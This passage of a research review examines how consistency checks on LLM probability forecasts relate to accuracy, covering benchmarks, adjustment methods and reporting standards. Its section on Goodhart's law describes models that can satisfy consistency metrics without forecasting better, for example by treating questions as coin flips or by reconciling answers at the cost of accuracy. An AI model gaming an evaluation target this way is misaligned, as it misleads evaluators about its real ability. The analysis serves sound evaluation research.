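Scores on the two conditional checks correlate well with accuracy in every column. Negation scores correlate fairly well with accuracy on questions from forecasting sites, but on news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly less accurate. A suite that contains only negation checks can therefore provide very little information about accuracy.

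Paleka and colleagues gave an oral presentation of this work at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract for that presentation, they claim that their metrics "correlate strongly" with Brier scores. The abstract of the paper leaves out "strongly", which fits the table better.

The correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters, after Paleka and colleagues excluded those with a Brier score above 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. Including forecasters that were both very inaccurate and very inconsistent would have favoured their hypothesis. If the remaining forecasters were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and from −0.75 to 0.21 for the correlation of −0.36. The real intervals are wider, because the same model with and without written reasoning counts as two forecasters.

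Better models may also be more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions, well below the figures for cond.

These numbers also put a floor on what remains after controlling for MMLU. If a check has a correlation of $r$ with the Brier score, and MMLU has a smaller positive correlation of $g$, the check's correlation among forecasters with equal MMLU scores is at least

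$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2-g^2}{1-g^2}}$$

however closely the check and MMLU are related. Under the arbitrage metric, this gives at least 0.88 for cond on questions from forecasting sites and 0.65 on news questions. For all checks together, it gives only 0.34 and 0.33. General knowledge therefore explains little of the result for cond, leaving aside sampling error, though MMLU may miss other abilities that help a model both to forecast and to stay consistent.

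### Models that hedge

On news questions under the arbitrage metric, the three best checks are `condcond`, `cond` and `but`, which are also the three that a forecaster who always answers 0.5 would fail. This may be because the weaker forecasters often answered near 0.5, which makes most other checks easy to pass. But the pattern doesn't hold on questions from forecasting sites, where `but` has a correlation of only 0.20 under the same metric.

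GPT-4o-mini's results look like those of a model that hedges. The next table gives the share of sets with an arbitrage score of at least 0.01. Only the two news columns come from comparable questions.

| Check | o1-mini, sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o-mini, news | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
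| And-or | 65% | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| Condcond | 30% | 54% | 85% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 27% | 35% |
| Average arbitrage score | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

GPT-4o-mini violates the But, Cond and CondCond checks much more often than the other seven. On those three, its average arbitrage score on news questions is about equal to o1-mini's. On the other seven, o1-mini's average is nearly four times as high, meaning it is less consistent. Paleka and colleagues describe o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models of its time, but it would score far worse than GPT-4o-mini on a suite that left out But, Cond and CondCond.

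### Adjusting the answers

If more consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, which takes a question, writes related ones, and asks GPT-4o-mini all of them. It treats the answers as market prices, finds the consistent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the price for the original question as its forecast.

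For a paraphrase, the system averages its answers to the two versions on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to get the new forecast. One round doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system then returns about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for its paraphrase. The researchers therefore applied the method to its own output, up to four times. Using all ten checks at that depth would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only a few.

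The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. Apart from the Brier scores, the figures are average arbitrage scores.

| | Unadjusted | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
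| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Condcond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation reduced negation violations to a ninth of their original size, but cond violations doubled and the forecasts became less accurate. All the loss of accuracy came in the first round, when the Brier score rose to 0.204. It then stayed between 0.201 and 0.202.

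The weights in the average may explain this. In every round, half the weight is on the model's answers to negated questions. If GPT-4o-mini forecasts worse on negated questions, as GPT-5.1 did, the adjustment carries those errors into its forecasts on the original questions from the first round.

The other two single-check versions did better. Adjusting for expected evidence lowered the average score on all ten checks. Its best Brier score was 0.171, after two rounds and again after three, and the best for paraphrase was 0.174. Paleka and colleagues don't regard these improvements as reliable. The improvements also may not come from consistency, because averaging several answers reduces noise. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten answers to the same question improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6%, about as much as these versions improved GPT-4o-mini's.

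### Training on consistency and outcomes

That paper also describes a more successful method. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads a group of related questions along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, then produces new forecasts. Its training gives about equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The researchers tested it on 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release.

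The table compares this method with versions that leave out one part and with some simpler alternatives. All figures are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The middle column covers negations and larger sets of outcomes whose probabilities must sum to 1.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
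| No consistency target | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No reasoning from GPT-5.1 | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent answers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles its own answers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The consistency target made the forecasts more consistent but had no measurable effect on accuracy. The Brier score was slightly better without the target, but the difference was well within chance. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on access to the reasoning behind each forecast. That reasoning can help a model judge which of two conflicting answers is better supported.

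The two methods that removed every violation did little for accuracy or harmed it. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers, it made them perfectly consistent but less accurate.

### Why a consistency target can be gamed

A measure often stops being a good one when people or programs optimise it (Goodhart's law). Consistency is easy to exploit because many sets of answers satisfy the same relations, and most of them are inaccurate. A model trained only to avoid violations gets the same reward for treating every base question as an independent coin flip as for forecasting well. Training favours whatever reduces violations most easily, whether or not the model intends to cheat.

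Paleka and colleagues warn that consistency could be "Goodharted" in this way, and cite their ArbitrageForecaster results as evidence that a forecaster can do well on consistency without becoming more accurate. Their adjusted forecaster looks very successful on the negation check alone, but its average violation across all ten checks rose by half.

They suggest picking checks at random for each question during training, which makes it harder to satisfy a single check at the expense of the others. But no selection of checks would be enough by itself to ensure accuracy. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 fails three of the ten checks, but a forecaster can pass all ten by treating base questions as independent coin flips, so that two of them both happening gets 0.25. Also training on known outcomes rewards the model for choosing accurate answers among the consistent ones. Keeping some relations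 out of training and using them only for testing helps too.

### Results for newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the correlation test with newer models. Later studies measure consistency in too many different ways to combine their results into one ranking, but they show that newer models are still inconsistent in some settings.

Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. But when GPT-5.1 forecast real events with web search, the sum typically differed from 1 by about 0.22 (an average squared gap of 0.047). It answered each question separately, so it may have found different evidence for an event and its negation.

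Much of that gap is noise, especially for negation pairs. Averaging ten forecasts per question reduced the squared gap by 76% for negation pairs but by only 21% for larger sets of outcomes. If the runs were independent, random variation accounts for about 85% of the squared gap in negation pairs and about a quarter in the larger sets.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, before and after training to forecast. Arbitrage violations fell by 67% on the consequence check and 75% on the AND check, but negation got worse. The drops could reflect a real improvement, or the trained model might give lower probabilities overall, since a model that always answers 0 passes the consequence and AND checks but fails negation. Publishing the average forecast before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

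### Consistency as a sign that one answer is right

The correlations above compare whole forecasters. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, asked whether consistency can also help tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4.1 write sentences on the topic of a question but irrelevant to its answer. For example, a sentence about tourists at a castle came before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers changed overall.

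The main comparison covers 16 models and six benchmarks. The next table gives the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Added context | Same question repeated | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
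| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

Added context works best on every benchmark, though often by a small margin. Paraphrases do slightly worse than repeating the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changed the question's meaning, in which case the model being tested could be right to change its answer.

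On statistics questions, even the best method is only a little better than chance. Wu and colleagues found that models kept giving the same wrong answers to a large group of these questions, perhaps because of a common misconception. They warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong". A builder can still use low consistency to choose which answers a person should check first, but high consistency is a poor reason to skip checking in a subject where such misconceptions are common.

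### What the 2028 benchmark can settle

Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 question sets about events up to 2028, with 300 for each check. One base question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The researchers call the benchmark a working prototype and tested only one forecaster on it, GPT-4o with written reasoning. Its results are in the last column of the earlier table of violation rates.

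The benchmark can already show whether one model contradicts itself more than another on these questions, or whether a new version has improved. Small differences on a single check mean little, because a rate near 50% on 300 independent sets has a 95% interval of about 6 percentage points either way. Models related to GPT-4o may also have an advantage, because GPT-4o wrote and checked the sets.

The benchmark can't yet show which model makes better long-term forecasts. Paleka and colleagues consider it the best available proxy, with many caveats. Their correlations come from events only weeks or months away, and a check that predicts accuracy over that period may not predict it over three years. Once the questions resolve, researchers can compare each forecaster's Brier score with its consistency violations from years earlier. This will be a fair test only for forecasts saved now, since later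 models' training data may include the outcomes.

The comparison between models is also getting harder to interpret. The questions date from October 2024, so a model with training data from 2026 may have been trained on some of the outcomes, while an older model has to forecast them all. Developers could also train on the published sets. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of a future benchmark secret.

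### What a report on a suite should state

A violation rate can be misleading by itself because it depends on how the model's probabilities are obtained. Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of questions, each pair asking about a label and its negation. When they used the probabilities that Qwen assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, the sum of the probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked Qwen to write its probabilities down, the average difference was 0.122. A report that names only the model therefore omits a choice that more than doubled the score in this study.

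The average miss and the violation rate can also rank models differently. Qwen's written probabilities missed by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev. But Jev's average miss was 0.064, about half of Qwen's, because Qwen's violations, though rarer, were much larger. Li and colleagues also asked Jev every question twice and estimated that noise alone would cause an average miss of 0.013, so most of Jev's inconsistency was systematic.

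Reports should give the results of manual checks separately for each relation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* found no faults in the 50 sets it checked for each of three relations, so the share of faulty sets is probably below 5.8% for each. The paper also pools all 150 sets to get a limit of 1.98%, but this assumes that the relations are equally common. Its test data had 1,580 negations and 1,562 chains of implications, but only 369 larger sets of outcomes.

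| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The tested model's exact version, the prompts and the method of obtaining probabilities | Each can change the score |
| The models that wrote and checked the questions | They may share blind spots with the tested model |
| The number of sets, rejected sets and manually checked sets for each relation | Readers can judge how many violations may be false alarms |
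| The average violation and violation rate for each relation, with the metric and threshold | An overall score can hide one bad relation or a few huge violations |
| The variation between repeated answers, and intervals that allow for shared base questions | Small differences between models may be chance |
| The scores of simple forecasters, such as one that always answers 0 or 0.5 | Readers can see how easily a model could pass without forecasting well |
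| The distribution of the model's answers | A good score may come from hedging or near-certainty |
| Any training or adjustment for consistency, and the relations it used | Results on those relations are weak evidence about the others |
| Accuracy on base questions with known outcomes | It is the only direct evidence that consistent answers are also good ones |
| Which analyses the researchers planned before seeing the results | A pattern found afterwards is more likely to be chance |
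| The questions, raw answers and scoring code | Others can look for faulty sets and recalculate the scores |
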